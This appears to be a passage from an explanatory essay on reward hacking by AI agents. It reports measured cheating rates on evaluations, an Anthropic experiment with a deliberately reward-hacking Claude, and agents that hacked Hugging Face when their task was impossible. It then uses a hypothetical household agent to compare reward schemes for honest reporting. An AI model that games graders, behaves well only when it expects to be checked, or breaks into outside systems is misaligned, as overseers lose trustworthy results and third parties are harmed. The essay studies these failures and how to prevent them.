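Results from released models suggest that training makes a large difference. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published data on how often AI agents cheat when they can pass a task without doing the work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that the rates across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time, and Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time.

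All of these models had the opportunity to cheat, so a loophole's existence doesn't determine how often an agent uses it. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, UK AISI similarly concluded that cheating on its cybersecurity tests depends not only on a model's ability but also substantially on its training, including alignment training. UK AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because the automated monitor it uses to detect cheating can miss cases.

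Gray Swan's figures don't show why the rates differ. GPT-6.2 Astra may care more about doing the task, or its developers may have trained it on cleaner tasks or penalised cheating more consistently. It may also be better at recognising a test of honesty. A reward-seeking model would behave well on such a test if it expected the grader to penalise cheating, so a low rate doesn't show whether a model is seeking reward or wants to do the work.

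Even the lowest rate would matter in a household, because a small chance of a fake each evening adds up over a year. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as saying that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day and should aim for a rate very close to zero.

Training can also improve behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train models on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness and fairness. The models then did better on most of the alignment benchmarks the team tried. But benchmarks have graders too, so this doesn't prove that the models' aims changed.

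Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 Anthropic experiment in which Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model cheated readily on graded tasks. On other tasks it was no worse than the ordinary version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. The household agent's checks score every evening, so the designer couldn't rely on the agent to cheat only on graded tasks.

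### When honesty earns nothing

The experiment was part of Anthropic's response to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Millidge blames the incident partly on the agents' task, which was impossible because the files it required were missing. The agents could see this almost from the start and could spend nearly all their reasoning time looking for another way to pass. They had no way to report the problem, so only exploitation could earn a reward.

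Millidge thinks the developers had the information to prevent this. Any language model asked whether agents should hack an outside company would have answered no, but the reward didn't include that judgement. The incident is also weak evidence about the agents' goals, because an agent whose only goal was to finish its task might have broken in too.

Under the agreement rule, an evening is just as hopeless when the housemate is away or too exhausted to smile. If the agent hires a visitor on such evenings, even rarely at first, training strengthens that behaviour because nothing else earns a reward. If the agent can't tell hopeless evenings from ordinary ones, it will also hire visitors on evenings when it could have won real affection.

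Rewarding the agent for reporting that affection is impossible doesn't fully solve this. Suppose acceptance is worth 10, honesty subtracts 4 and the staged visitor subtracts 3.5. Honesty then yields 6 on an ordinary evening, and the visitor yields 6.5 on any evening. A fixed reward for that report has to exceed 6.5 to beat the visitor, but then the agent would rather report failure every evening than earn affection.

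The designer can avoid this by verifying reports. Suppose she gives a reward of 8 for each report she upholds, and she upholds 90% of true reports and 10% of false ones. A true report is then worth 7.2 on average, more than the 6.5 from hiring the visitor, and a false one is worth only 0.8. But reporting helps only on hopeless evenings. On ordinary evenings the agent would still hire the visitor, because 6.5 is more than the 6 it would otherwise get.

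Millidge suggests having the agent report the probability that its appeal will succeed, and penalising it by the square of its error. If the agent estimates a 30% chance and reports that, its expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If it reports 90% instead, the expected penalty is 0.57. The agent therefore gains nothing by exaggerating how hopeless an evening is.

Millidge would also include tasks that the developers know to be impossible, and penalise the agent if it doesn't appeal. The household designer could set such a task on an evening when the housemate is abroad and out of contact. If both checks still accept, she has found a joint error without judging anyone's feelings. The agent might learn to recognise these evenings and be honest only then, so Millidge would also force appeals at random moments in ordinary tasks. He would penalise the agent if it rated an appeal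 likely to succeed but hadn't already made one itself.
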